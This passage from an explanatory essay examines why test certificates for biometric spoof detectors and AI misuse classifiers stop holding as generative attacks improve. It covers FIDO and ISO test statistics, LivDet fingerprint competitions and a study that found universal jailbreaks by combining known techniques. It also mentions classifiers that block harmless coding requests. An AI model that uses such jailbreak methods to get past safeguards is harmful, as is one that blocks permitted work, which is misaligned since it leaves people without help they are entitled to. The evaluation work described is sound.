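# Why certifications of spoof detectors and misuse classifiers lose validity as generative attacks improve

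## What a detector certificate claims

A detector sorts its inputs into attacks and genuine or acceptable inputs. Biometric spoof detectors check that the face, finger or voice at a sensor comes from a living person who is present, not from a photograph, silicone copy or recording. Misuse classifiers are AI models that screen the requests sent to a larger AI model, or the answers it produces, and block the harmful ones. Most buyers have no laboratory to test detectors, so they rely on certificates. A certificate is a third party's statement that a named version of a detector met a stated error limit in a specific test on a specific date.

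Face login to a bank account is a common use of a spoof detector. The customer holds up a phone, and the app compares the camera image with a stored picture. A sharp photograph of the customer can pass this comparison because it shows much the same features, so a second check looks for signs of a fake. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1 (2023) calls this second check presentation attack detection. One form of it, liveness detection, looks for signs such as a pulse, the way skin absorbs light, or a movement on request.

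Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the misuse classifiers that guard the company's model Claude Fable 5. These are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and stop the reply when the task looks like potentially harmful hacking. As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately set them to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless. A classifier Anthropic added in June 2026 blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than its predecessor did. A programmer who asks the model to find the bug in some networking code may therefore get a notice that an older, less capable model will answer instead.

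A false positive occurs when a detector rejects legitimate use, as when a classifier blocks a programmer's harmless request or a banking app turns away a customer in bad light. The opposite error is a missed attack. A vendor can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, so a certificate that covers only missed attacks omits how often the detector rejects legitimate use.

### The parts of the claim

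The word "certified" stands in for a sentence with at least eight parts. Filled in for an invented product, Tarnwick Face Login, they look like this:

| Part | Entry for Tarnwick | What tends to be left in "Tarnwick is certified" |
|---|---|---|
| Product version | Face Login 4.2.0 with server build 118 | The product name |
| Decision threshold | A liveness score of 0.80 or more passes; 3% of genuine users fail at that setting | Nothing |
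| Attack species | Printed photo, photo on a tablet, replayed video, paper mask, silicone mask | Nothing, or "spoofs" |
| Attacker resources | 24 hours per species, ordinary materials, cooperative victims | Sometimes a level number |
| Test environment | Two named phones, indoor office light | Nothing |
| Date | 2–13 March 2026 | Sometimes the year |
| Error limit | At most 5% of the attacks of any one species get through | "Passed", or "0%" |
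| Statistical confidence | 0 of 150 attacks got through per species and phone, so 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2% | Nothing |

(The last entry treats the 150 attempts as independent draws from one species, which is generous if they all used the same few masks.)

Real documents come fairly close to the middle column. iBeta's *251006 Identy PAD Level 2 Conformance Letter* (2025), from a test laboratory in Colorado, names the software (Identy.io Face SDK v6.3.0), two phones with their operating systems, and the test dates, 23 September to 6 October 2025. Testers had up to 24 hours on each phone for each of five species, or types of fake. They worked with cooperative subjects, people willing to provide good images of their own faces. They presented 150 fakes of each species on each phone, 1,500 in all, and none passed as live. The letter doesn't give a threshold or name the five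 species, and it refers the reader to a fuller report for the false positive rate. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since the testing standard, listed in the Czech database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh as *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), lets laboratories keep the recipes for fakes out of reports for general circulation.

The version number looks like the dullest entry and is easy to misread. iBeta's *250725 Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) covers a device called the iBar 600E with version 2.4.2 of its detection algorithm: 900 attacks, none successful. iBeta's *251230 Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) covers the same device with version 2.5.3, against 750 attacks at the harder level, again with none successful. A buyer who puts the two together might conclude that the iBar has passed both levels. In these two letters no single version has. Common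 Criteria, the international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, draws the line just as finely: after an update from v1.0 to v1.0.1 the certificate no longer applies, according to CC Users Forum, in *What happens when a certified product changes?*

The threshold matters because anyone can reach a 0% attack acceptance rate by making a detector strict enough. *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* illustrates this with one face, finger or voice system given the same fakes at two settings. At the strict setting, it accepts no fakes but rejects 65% of genuine users. At a usable setting, where it rejects 1% of genuine users, it accepts 41% of the fakes. A 0% rate reported without the threshold and the false positive rate could therefore describe either a very good product or an unusable one.

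Buyers often first hear of a product without the details that limit its certificate. Biometric Update's *Jumio leads latest PAD assessments from iBeta with Level 2 compliance* gives the version, phone and operating system in the body of the article, but only the company and the level in the headline. The same outlet's *FaceTec scores perfect Level-2 biometric presentation attack detection certification from iBeta* presents a laboratory result as a "perfect" certification. In GovLoop's *Common Criteria what some vendors don't tell you*, a blogger complains that vendors quote the assurance level and leave out the exact product and the requirements behind it, perhaps because the full description is long and dates quickly. ISO/IEC (2026), in the introduction to the Common Criteria standard, advise purchasers to check which security properties the evaluators examined, and by what methods, before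 deciding that the result applies to them.

Some omissions from a certificate do more damage than others. The version and threshold change only when the vendor changes them, so a careful buyer can ask about them. The species list and the attacker resources used in testing become outdated when someone outside the company invents a better fake or finds a cheaper way to make an existing one. This can happen without any change to the product, and the certificate's date is the buyer's only clue that it may have.

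The same eight parts apply to a misuse classifier, with families of prompts in place of masks, though the practice of writing them all down is newer there. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is a sort of third-party assurance, but without an attack set, a number of attempts or an error limit, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a test of four companies' flagship models by the AI safety group FAR.AI, gives much more detail: model versions, the week of testing, the number of attacks, a definition of success and confidence intervals.

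### Three questions

People take a certificate as the answer to at least three questions: whether the detector stopped the attacks in the test, whether it will stop similar attacks, and whether it will stop actual attackers. In a fixed test, the laboratory chooses the attacks beforehand and does not revise them in response to the detector. Such a test directly answers only the first question.

In the Tarnwick case, the detector stopped all of these attacks on those phones in March. Anthropic makes the same type of claim when it reports that its new classifier blocks one specific bypass, which Amazon researchers had found, in over 99% of cases. Such claims are useful and can be true.

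FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), following ISO/IEC, defines an attack species as a class of fakes that share a production method. If a laboratory tested a detector on silicone masks, ordinary statistics can estimate how well it will stop other silicone masks made by the same method, within limits that depend on how many masks and faces the testers used. A mask in a new material belongs to another species, and the test results provide no statistical basis for estimating whether the detector will stop it.

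The introduction to part 3 of the 30107 series (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains why a detector's error rates don't transfer to new kinds of fakes. In a test of ordinary face or fingerprint matching, the subjects stand for a population of users, and a different group of people should produce about the same error rates. Fakes have no such population. A fake finger's age, thickness, moisture and mixture of ingredients can each alter the detector's response, so a tester could easily define tens of thousands of species, or kinds of fake, from the materials already known. A proper analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its error rates would still not transfer to the next new material. *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* says that a reported result "does not provide any information" about attacks outside the test. That is perhaps a little too strong, since a detector that stopped five species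 is surely more likely to stop a sixth than one that stopped none, but nobody can tell from the certificate how much more likely.

Whether a detector will stop attackers depends partly on which fakes they choose. ISO/IEC compare two systems that each face ten species of fake. The first catches every fake from nine species and misses every fake from the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second catches 85% of each species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who learns about the tenth species will use nothing else and will get in every time. An error rate over a fixed collection of fakes measures performance on that collection. A bank's risk also depends on who wants to get in, what they know about the detector and how often they can try.

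### Attacks, and what generative models change

A presentation attack is a fake shown to a biometric sensor, such as a silicone finger, a mask, or a video replayed on a tablet. The ISO/IEC 30107 tests cover only presentation attacks, so Tarnwick's certificate has no bearing on injection attacks, which bypass the sensor. In an injection attack, as described in the 2024 European specification that iTeh Standards publishes as *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the attacker replaces the sample from the capture device with another one before the system extracts features from it. A deepfake video held up to a phone's camera is a presentation attack, while the same video fed into the app as if it came from the camera is an injection attack.

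The counterpart for AI models is the jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five risk areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

An attack in any of these forms is adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to the particular detector. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) contrasts adaptive attacks with static ones, which are fixed templates whose makers never observe the defence. Attacks that use AI can be of either kind. Timm and colleagues class an attack as static if a language model rewrites a harmful request once, without seeing how the target responds. They class it as dynamic,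 their word for adaptive, if the attacker queries the target repeatedly and changes the prompt based on its responses.

Generative models, which produce new images, voices or text, improve the quality of fakes, so a flaw that a detector relied on last year may be absent this year. They also make fakes easier to produce, because a person with no skill in sculpture, sound editing or prompt writing can have a model do the work. An attacker can therefore make many more attempts, and a detector that misses one fake in a thousand will let through about ten if somebody sends ten thousand. The attacker can also generate many variants, keep whichever gets furthest and vary that one again. The attacks that reach the detector are then no longer a sample of anything a laboratory could have collected in advance.

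### The case for fixed tests

Despite its weaknesses, there is a strong case for basing a certificate on a fixed test, and much of it rests on what buyers had before. *FIDO launches Biometric Component Certification Program to grade biometric products* (SecureIDNews, 2018) reports that when the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, started its biometric certification programme, customers were doing their own checks and vendors had to prove their performance afresh to each one. With a shared test, an accredited laboratory follows published rules, replacing many private demonstrations in which the vendor may well have picked the fakes. ISO/IEC lists comparability, repeatability and transparency as the aims of a planned standard for testing deepfake detection.

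Timm and colleagues show how a common set of attacks makes models comparable. They assembled 67 known jailbreak techniques, excluded every method that adapts to the target, and tested 1,000 random combinations. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The method also allowed them to compare older and newer models. Among attacks composed by experts, ten were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did as badly or worse in the other four areas. Without a common set of attacks, the biology result could have been mistaken for general progress.

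The same study also shows that a fixed test can rank products quite well and still be far off about how often a competent attacker would succeed. When experts chose the combinations, still without adapting them to any one model, 385 of 500 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 of 500 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two models ranked in the same order as before, but the share of attacks that worked rose about twelvefold for Grok and twenty-fivefold for Gemini.

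Tests are easier to repeat with prompts than with masks or fake fingers. Anyone can resend the same text, but a fake finger dries out, and some technicians press it harder than others. ISO/IEC acknowledge that error rates for spoof detectors are not necessarily reproducible between laboratories.

The strongest argument for certification is that it can identify weak products. A failure is firmer evidence than a pass, because an evaluator can reject a detector that accepts a printed photograph without any theory about future attackers. Timm and colleagues say that meeting their own standard does not guarantee a secure model, but that a model that fails it is open to attacks other developers already know how to block.

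Common Criteria evaluators use fixed tests similarly, as a first stage. According to *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a spoof detector must first show adequate detection rates, possibly against a standard toolbox of fakes. The evaluator then tries to break it within an agreed limit on effort. If the evaluator builds even one "golden fake", a fake that gets in reliably, the product fails, whatever its detection rate was against the toolbox.

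## How spoof-detection tests work and what their numbers prove

A laboratory that tests a spoof detector needs a method and a pass mark, and these usually come from different places. The method comes from ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), which defines the error rates and lists what a laboratory must report. It contains no pass mark, so no product can become "ISO certified" against spoofs, as iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) explains. Whoever runs the certification scheme sets the pass mark. The FIDO Alliance publishes its pass marks and its whole test procedure in version 4.1 of its biometric requirements (January 2025).

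### From volunteers to a count

Under the FIDO procedure, the laboratory recruits 15 people. Each of three age bands (18–30, 31–50, 51 and over) must supply 25–40% of them, and men and women must each make up 40–60%. Everyone enrols in the product as an ordinary user would, following the vendor's written instructions. The laboratory then collects the raw material for the fakes, which for a fingerprint test could be a print left on a surface or an image from a second scanner.

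Next the laboratory picks 14 attack species. Six come from Level A, which covers fakes that a layman can make in a day with standard equipment, such as a printed photo or a photo on a phone screen. Eight come from Level B, which covers fakes that take up to a week, some proficiency, specialised equipment, or source material that is harder to get, such as a video of the victim. Paper masks and moulded gelatin fingers are typical of Level B. The laboratory must tailor four of the eight to the technology of the product under test, and FIDO's biometric secretariat approves the selection. The laboratory then makes one fake of each species for each person, 210 in all.

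The vendor receives the recipes, procedures and materials "well in advance of testing". This presumably prevents disputes, but it also lets the vendor prepare for the attacks in the test.

Before using a fake to test a detector, the laboratory checks that the fake could work, for instance by trying it on another biometric system without spoof detection. Otherwise, the detector could get credit for rejecting a smudged print that no system would have matched anyway.

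An operator then runs ten transactions with each fake. A transaction may include several attempts and ends when the product accepts or rejects the fake. With 15 fakes per species, this makes 150 transactions per species and 2,100 over the 14 species. The vendor chooses the decision threshold beforehand and cannot change it during the test. The laboratory counts how many transactions end in acceptance.

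Some products give no response when they detect a possible fake, so a failure to capture anything counts as a transaction but not as an acceptance. If a product doesn't register a type of fake at all, the laboratory may stop after three examples and record a 0% acceptance rate. That rate is then based on three examples instead of the fifteen used for other types, though the laboratory must document the smaller number.

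The FIDO Alliance says its test focuses on "presentation attacks which require minimal expertise". It defines a Level C for fakes that need experts, bespoke equipment or more than a week, such as silicone masks, 3D-printed faces and the more sophisticated deepfake videos, but the test includes no species from that level. Level names also mean different things in different schemes. iBeta lists silicone, latex and resin masks as typical of its Level 2, with up to $300 of material per species. iBeta's Level 2 test can therefore include a silicone mask, which FIDO's test excludes.

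### Three error rates

ISO defines separate rates for the spoof detector alone and for the full system, in which the detector works together with the software that compares the sample with the enrolled person. The three main ones have unwieldy names: attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) and impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). As formulas they are simple proportions:

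APCER = (attacks of one species that the detector classes as genuine) ÷ (all attacks of that species)

BPCER = (genuine presentations that the detector classes as attacks) ÷ (all genuine presentations)

IAPAR = (attacks of one species that the full system accepts) ÷ (all attacks of that species)

BPCER is the detector's false positive rate, and IAPAR is the attack acceptance rate. APCER and IAPAR can differ a lot for the same fakes, because a full system accepts a fake only if it looks alive and matches the victim. Suppose 60 of 150 masks pass as live, but 45 of these look too little like the victim to match. APCER is 40% and IAPAR is 10%. A bank cares more about the 10%, since it counts break-ins. But the spoof detector passed the 45 masks that failed to match, and an attacker with a better picture of the victim might get many of them accepted.

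FIDO sets its limits on IAPAR. iBeta offers both kinds of test, and a "liveness only" result from iBeta is an APCER.

The 2023 edition of the ISO standard added a combined figure, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate, which is the sum of IAPAR and the false reject rate at the same threshold. For the system described earlier, this is 65% at the strict setting (0% + 65%) and 42% at the usable one (41% + 1%). A system can therefore no longer get a perfect score by rejecting most genuine users.

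Both attack rates apply to a single species, whereas an average across species could hide a high acceptance rate for one of them. FIDO's limits for remote identity checks, where a customer proves who they are with a selfie and an identity document, illustrate this. FIDO allows at most 84 acceptances in 2,100 transactions, or 4% overall. If that were the only limit, a product could accept 84 of the 150 fakes of one species, or 56%, and still pass by stopping all the others. FIDO also sets a 7% limit for each species, which allows at most 10 acceptances out of 150. The overall limit is still needed because a product that accepts 10 of 150 from every species meets the 7% limit each time but accepts 140 fakes in total, more than the 84 allowed.

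When ISO does reduce several species to one number, the APCER "at the given attack potential", it uses the rate for the most successful species among those that require a given level of attacker skill and resources.

### How the limits changed

| FIDO text | Species (Level A + Level B) | Limit on accepted fakes | Limit on rejected genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft | 6 + 4 | Under 20% for five of the six and three of the four; under 50% for all | 3% |
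| October 2020 | 6 + 6 | Under 7% for every species | 5% |
| December 2021 | 6 + 8 | 15% per species (Level 1) or 7% (Level 2) | 5% |
| January 2025, authenticators | 6 + 8 | 15% or 7% per species, depending on level | 5% or 7% |
| January 2025, remote identity | 6 + 8 | 7% per species and 4% overall | 5% or 7% |

The FIDO Alliance's 2018 draft called for ten people and five transactions per fake, or 50 transactions for each species of fake. A product could accept the fake in 24 of those 50 transactions, nearly half, for one species at each level and still pass.

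By October 2020 the FIDO Alliance had cut the limit to 7% for every species. In the same revision it raised the allowed share of rejected genuine users from 3% to 5%. It gave no explanation alongside the changes, but they may well be linked, because lowering one error rate tends to raise the other.

In 2021 the FIDO Alliance added a 15% tier as Level 1 and kept 7% for Level 2, so a vendor could again get a certificate with twice the acceptance rate allowed the year before. It also raised the number of Level B species from six to eight and cut the number of people from 25 to 15. The remote identity programme, added in 2024, has the tightest limits of the series.

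iBeta's limits looked much stricter in 2022: no acceptances at Level 1, and 1% at Level 2. But its tests used five or six species where FIDO's used 14, and six to ten people where FIDO's used 15. Which scheme is harder to pass depends on the product.

### What a pass at the limit proves

FIDO allows for statistical uncertainty when it tests for false accepts, where a stranger presents their own face or finger. The upper end of an 80% confidence interval must be below the limit. The spoof limits are plain counts with no such margin. In 150 transactions, a 7% limit allows at most 10 acceptances and a 15% limit allows at most 22.

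Ten acceptances in 150 is 6.7%. But a product whose true rate was 11% would score that well or better about one time in twenty, so at 95% confidence all that follows is a true rate below about 11%. To show a rate below 7% at the 80% confidence that FIDO demands for false accepts, the product would need seven acceptances or fewer. (These figures treat the 150 transactions as independent, which flatters the test, for reasons that come up below.)

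A vendor would be unwise to build a product that only just meets the limit. A product with a true acceptance rate of exactly 7% for every species has about a 52% chance of passing on any one species, but roughly a one in ten thousand chance of passing on all 14. The FIDO Alliance therefore expects vendors to aim well below the stated figure. This reasoning doesn't hold for an uneven product, because one that stops 13 species completely and accepts 10% of the fourteenth still has about a one in ten chance of earning a 7% certificate.

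### Zero acceptances and the rule of three

Many vendors report no acceptances. A detector that accepts no spoofs in 150 attempts may still have a true acceptance rate above zero, and a short calculation gives the highest plausible rate.

Let p be the true acceptance rate for a species and n the number of independent trials. Each trial fails to get in with probability 1 − p, so the chance of no acceptances in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean score is very unlikely. The upper bound at confidence C is the value of p at which a clean score has a probability of only 1 − C:

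(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(1 − C). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ −ln(1 − C) ÷ n

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". At 80% confidence, −ln(0.20) is 1.609, so the bound is 1.61/n.

For n = 150, the rule gives a bound of 2.0% at 95% confidence and 1.1% at 80%. The "below 2%" in the entry for Tarnwick Face Login comes from this calculation. iBeta's 2022 full-system test had 60 presentations per species, which gives a bound of about 5% at 95% confidence.

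FIDO applies the rule to matching errors. Its 245 volunteers form 29,890 pairs, and if no pair produces a false accept, the upper bound on the false accept rate at 80% confidence is 1.61/29,890, or about 0.005%. This figure looks far more impressive than any spoof-test result, and a buyer could easily mistake it for one. The Alliance warns that the false accept rate gives no information about a dedicated attack, because the "impostors" in the test make no effort to look like anyone else.

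### Fifteen people are not 150 trials

The derivation multiplied 1 − p by itself n times, which is valid only if the trials are independent. The 150 transactions for a species are ten presentations each of 15 fakes, so they are not fully independent. A paper mask with badly cut eyeholes will probably fail all ten times, while a mask of a volunteer whose face the detector handles poorly may get in all ten times. Presenting the same mask again adds some information, because the angle and light differ a little, but less than presenting a new mask of a new person would.

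Statisticians often correct for this with an "effective" number of trials:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of presentations per fake, ten in this case, and ρ is the correlation between presentations of the same fake. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. For a clean score on 150 transactions, using the exact formula in place of the approximation:

| Correlation ρ | Effective trials | Upper bound at 80% confidence | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
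|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 79 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| 0.3 | 41 | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 27 | 5.7% | 10.4% |
| 1 | 15 | 10.2% | 18.1% |

A correlation of 0.3 doesn't seem unreasonable for one mask shown to one phone ten times, and at that level a perfect score is compatible with a true acceptance rate for fakes around FIDO's 7% limit. The correlation can't be estimated from a perfect score, because when every fake is rejected, the data look the same whatever the correlation is. It has to be estimated from another test in which a few fakes got in, or guessed. For a test with only six people, the worst case at 95% confidence is a true rate of 39%.

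FIDO takes this problem into account for false accepts. The laboratory estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many artificial samples from the real data. It draws people first and then transactions for each person, so results from one person stay together. Bootstrapping doesn't help when a test records no false accepts, because every resample also contains only rejections. FIDO doesn't require a bootstrap or any other confidence bound for the spoof limits.

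The grouping also changes what a non-zero score means. Ten acceptances in 150 could come from ten different masks that were each accepted once, or from a single mask that was accepted every time. In the second case, one volunteer in 15 had no protection against that species, and the product still meets the 7% limit.

Which of these is worse depends on how many tries an attacker gets, and the certificate looks the same in both cases. FIDO requires remote identity products to allow at most five transactions, though the laboratory switches such limits off during the test. An attacker with five tries succeeds against about 29% of victims if every transaction carries an independent 6.7% risk, but against only 6.7% if one person in 15 is defenceless and everyone else is safe, because extra tries then gain nothing.

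### Where the inference stops

Within a species, then, the test supports a limited conclusion. New paper masks made by the laboratory's recipe, depicting people who weren't in the test and presented in much the same way, should succeed at a rate below the bound. The 15 tested masks are a sample, though a small one, of masks made this way of similar people.

An attacker may not perform like the laboratory's operator, though. FIDO asks the test crew to allow for natural variation across the ten presentations, so the measured rate is an average over good and bad ones, but an attacker can practise until all of them are good. According to ISO, any rate above zero proves only that the fake can succeed, and training could raise the rate. ISO considers it valid for a security evaluation to assume that the attacker always uses the best possible quality, and to rate separately how much effort that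 quality takes.

The test results put no bound on the acceptance rate for a species that was not tested. The probability of any result depends only on the true acceptance rates of the 14 tested species, so the result is equally likely whether the product stops every fake of a fifteenth species or accepts every one. Increasing the number of independent trials per species from 150 to 15,000 would lower the bound for each tested species from 2% to 0.02%, but the rate for the fifteenth could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

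The 14 species could themselves serve as the sample if the laboratory drew them at random from all the species that attackers will use. Each species would then be one trial, and the rule of three would apply with n = 14. If none of the 14 defeats the product, as many as 19% of the species in use might still defeat it (the upper bound at 95% confidence). Getting that bound below 1% would take about 300 species. With 15 people per species and ten presentations per fake, that means 4,500 fakes and 45,000 transactions.

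Even this is too generous, because laboratories don't draw species at random. They choose from known recipes within limits on skill and cost, and FIDO laboratories also send the recipes to the vendor. Attackers have a strong incentive to use something other than those recipes.

FIDO counts each make and model of printer as a separate species, so, read strictly, a product that stopped photos from six printers has no record against a seventh. But if the detector measures depth, an engineer can predict the result with some confidence, because a sheet of paper is flat whichever printer it came from. That confidence comes from knowing how the detector works, and it would be almost as strong after 15 presentations as after 150. It is no longer justified once a fake has the property that the detector measures.

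Which attacks a test result covers therefore depends partly on how attacks are grouped into species. ISO groups them by a common production method, a criterion that was easier to apply to gelatin and glue than it is to deepfakes. FIDO's list of face species includes videos from "readily available, inexpensive deepfake tools" that animate a single photograph. Two such tools, or two versions of one tool, may leave quite different traces in the picture. If they count as one production method, 150 rejected videos from last year's version are evidence about this year's. Otherwise, the new version is an untested species, and p₁₅ could have any value.

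## New fakes and new attack routes that the tests left out

An untested species does no harm until somebody uses it. How much harm it then does depends on how often the system accepts it and on its share of all attacks. With w for a species' share of the attacks and a for its attack acceptance rate, the overall rate is a sum over species:

overall acceptance rate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Suppose Tarnwick Face Login accepts 1% of the fakes of every species in its test, and 50% of the fakes of one species that the laboratory never tried. As long as nobody uses the new species, 1% of attacks get in. Once it makes up 20% of attacks, the share of attacks that get in rises to 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 50% = 10.8%, even though the software, the threshold and the certificate haven't changed.

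| New species' share of attacks | Overall acceptance rate | Share of successful attacks that use the new species |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 5% | 3.45% | 72% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 20% | 10.8% | 93% |
| 50% | 25.5% | 98% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

The rate passes 4%, FIDO's overall limit for remote identity checks, when the new species makes up about 6% of attacks. Better detection of the tested species barely lowers it. If the new species made up 20% of attacks, a vendor that cut the acceptance rate for tested species from 1% to zero would lower the overall rate only from 10.8% to 10%.

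A certificate gives a buyer information about some of the acceptance rates (the a's) but none of the weights (the w's). FIDO's overall limit applies to a test with the same number of transactions for each of 14 species, which amounts to assuming that attackers use those 14 equally often and nothing else. Real attackers move to whatever works, so the weights shift towards the species with the highest acceptance rate. In the example, this shift eventually raises the overall acceptance rate to 50%.

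### Sixteen years of fake fingers

The 50% is invented, and it matters a good deal whether the real figure for a new fake is closer to 5% or 95%. The longest public record comes from LivDet, a fingerprint competition held every two years since the University of Cagliari and Clarkson University founded it in 2009. In its main part, entrants train a detector on images of real and fake fingers and submit the software, which the organisers run on new images. The organisers don't present LivDet as an official quality certification, and many entries come from university groups, so the results are evidence about how detectors cope with novelty, and only indirectly about certified products.

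Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series*, averaged the error rates of the three best entries in each of the first seven editions:

| Edition | Fakes in the test | Fakes missed | Genuine fingers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Gelatine, silicone, Play-Doh | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| 2011 | Six familiar materials | 27.0% | 23.5% |
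| 2013 | Familiar materials, some moulds from prints left on a surface | 21.6% | 6.3% |
| 2015 | Some materials absent from the training images | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| 2017 | Only materials absent from the training images | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2019 | The same, including mixtures of materials | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| 2021 | The same, with half the fakes from a new kind of mould | 27.0% | 1.1% |

The test materials were much the same in the first three editions, and entrants could prepare for them. Vendors in a FIDO test can prepare in a similar way because they have the recipes beforehand. The organisers came to suspect that entrants were tuning their detectors to particular materials, so in 2015 they tested a few materials that were not in the training images, including a two-part silicone rubber.

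In the 2017 competition, the test fakes were all made from materials that were not in the training data. According to *LivDet 2017 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition 2017* (2018), the training fakes were made of wood glue and two silicones, Ecoflex and Body Double, while the test fakes were made of gelatine, latex and liquid Ecoflex. One operator made the training fakes and two other people made the test fakes, since a real attacker is unlikely to share the skills of the person who prepared the training data. The best of the 17 entries still classified 95% of images correctly. Gelatine, an ordinary material, was the hardest to detect. On one of the three scanners, the winning entry caught 99% of the liquid Ecoflex fakes and 83% of the gelatine ones.

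This is the best evidence against the pessimistic calculation. Errors fell even though the organisers made the test harder, and if the detector in the Tarnwick example accepted 5% of the new species instead of 50%, the overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.8%. But the 2017 test was easier than it sounds, because some of the people in it also appeared in the training images, which helps a detector, and a beginner made some of the fakes. In 2019 the organisers kept the training images and tested with liquid Ecoflex again, and this material went from very easy to detect to about as hard as the others. Micheletto and colleagues attribute this to the change in makers and users, along with the different detectors entered. If they are right, the acceptance rate for a species depends partly on who makes the fakes.

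The 2021 edition added a new way of making moulds. The attacker photographs a fingerprint that the victim has left on a phone screen, cleans up the image by computer, prints it on a transparent sheet and casts the fake from that. The organisers call this ScreenSpoof. It needs no cooperation from the victim, whereas in the conventional method the victim presses a finger into soft silicone. Casula, Micheletto and colleagues (2021), in *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition*, cast the same test materials in both kinds of mould, so the comparison comes close to isolating the method. These are four of the ten entries in the main challenge, on a scanner made by the company Dermalog:

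| Entry | Conventional fakes missed | ScreenSpoof fakes missed | Full system accepts conventional | Full system accepts ScreenSpoof | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LivDet21CanC1 | 0.2% | 59.1% | 0.1% | 33.8% | 2.8% |
| LivDet21DanC1 | 0.3% | 31.6% | 0.2% | 23.6% | 2.3% |
| ALD_B | 4.9% | 66.4% | 2.2% | 21.5% | 11.9% |
| hallymMMC | 7.7% | 26.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 49.1% |

With the first two entries, a quarter to a third of the fakes made with the new moulds got through the full system, including the comparison with the enrolled finger. Both entries would have looked excellent in a test with conventional moulds. The last entry rejected nearly all of the new fakes, but it also rejected half of its genuine users.

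All ten entries missed more ScreenSpoof fakes than conventional ones on this scanner. On the other scanner, seven missed more ScreenSpoof fakes and three missed fewer, so a new kind of fake does not always help the attacker. LivDet21DanC1, for example, missed 25% of the conventional fakes there but only 3% of the ScreenSpoof ones.

The 2013 edition had already included fakes made from prints left on a surface, which were lifted with magnetic powder, a forensic technique. Micheletto and colleagues concluded that these fakes were far from a real threat. A tester could reasonably have dropped the whole category after that, but by 2021 a phone camera and some image processing had made it one of the most effective kinds of fake.

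The new moulds caused only some of the errors in 2021. The three best entries also missed 17% of the conventional fakes. Micheletto and colleagues suspect a gap in the training images, which included silicone and rubber but nothing like glue. Detectors can also continue to miss fakes made from old materials. In 2017 the organisers also tested complete fingerprint readers, and the best of them missed 1.6% of fakes overall but 10% of those made from Play-Doh, a material used in the first edition.

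### New scanners, and a step back

A known type of fake can also be presented on a device the detector wasn't trained on. *LivDet2023* (2023) reports on a competition that used four scanners. For two of them, entrants received the scanner's model name and images of both real and fake fingers. For the other two, they received only images of real fingers, without the scanner's name. The 17 entries missed an average of 14.9% of the fakes on the known scanners and 39.6% on the unknown ones.

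The gap is more likely due to the change of scanner, together with the lack of fakes to train on, than to the type of fake. The organisers used only ScreenSpoof fakes on the unknown scanners, but on the known scanners the entries missed only about 15% of ScreenSpoof fakes on average. Results also varied widely between entries. On one of the unknown scanners, an entry from the University of Naples missed every fake, while one from Peking University missed fewer than 1%.

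On the same two scanner models, the share of ScreenSpoof fakes that the average entry missed fell from more than half in 2021 to about 15% in 2023, although the training images still contained none of these fakes.

It is unclear whether this progress lasted. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) describes an edition in which the organisers supplied no training images, so entrants had to find their own. Only three teams took part. In 2023, the better of two entries from the Chinese company JIIOV had missed under 5% of ScreenSpoof fakes on both known scanner models. The company's new entry in 2025 missed 46% on one of those scanner models and 49% on the other, against about 7% of conventional fakes. The software and most of the casting materials had changed since 2023, so it is impossible to tell which change was responsible.

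The other two entries on those scanners show how hard it is to interpret a single error rate. One missed only 16% of fakes, but its full system rejected 99.7% of genuine users. The other, from Dermalog, missed 96%. In another challenge of the same competition, the company's detector missed 1% to 3% of the conventional fakes, so the 96% probably reflects how it scaled its scores rather than what it can detect.

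Dermalog also entered a detector for fingers photographed with a phone. It was at least 95% accurate on three phone models, all of which had also been used to take training images. On a fourth, a Huawei, accuracy fell to 56%. The detector let almost no fakes through on that phone, but it rejected 93% of genuine fingers. An operator would soon have to loosen the detector's settings to accept more genuine fingers, and the attack acceptance rate would then be unknown.

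### Face detectors in government tests

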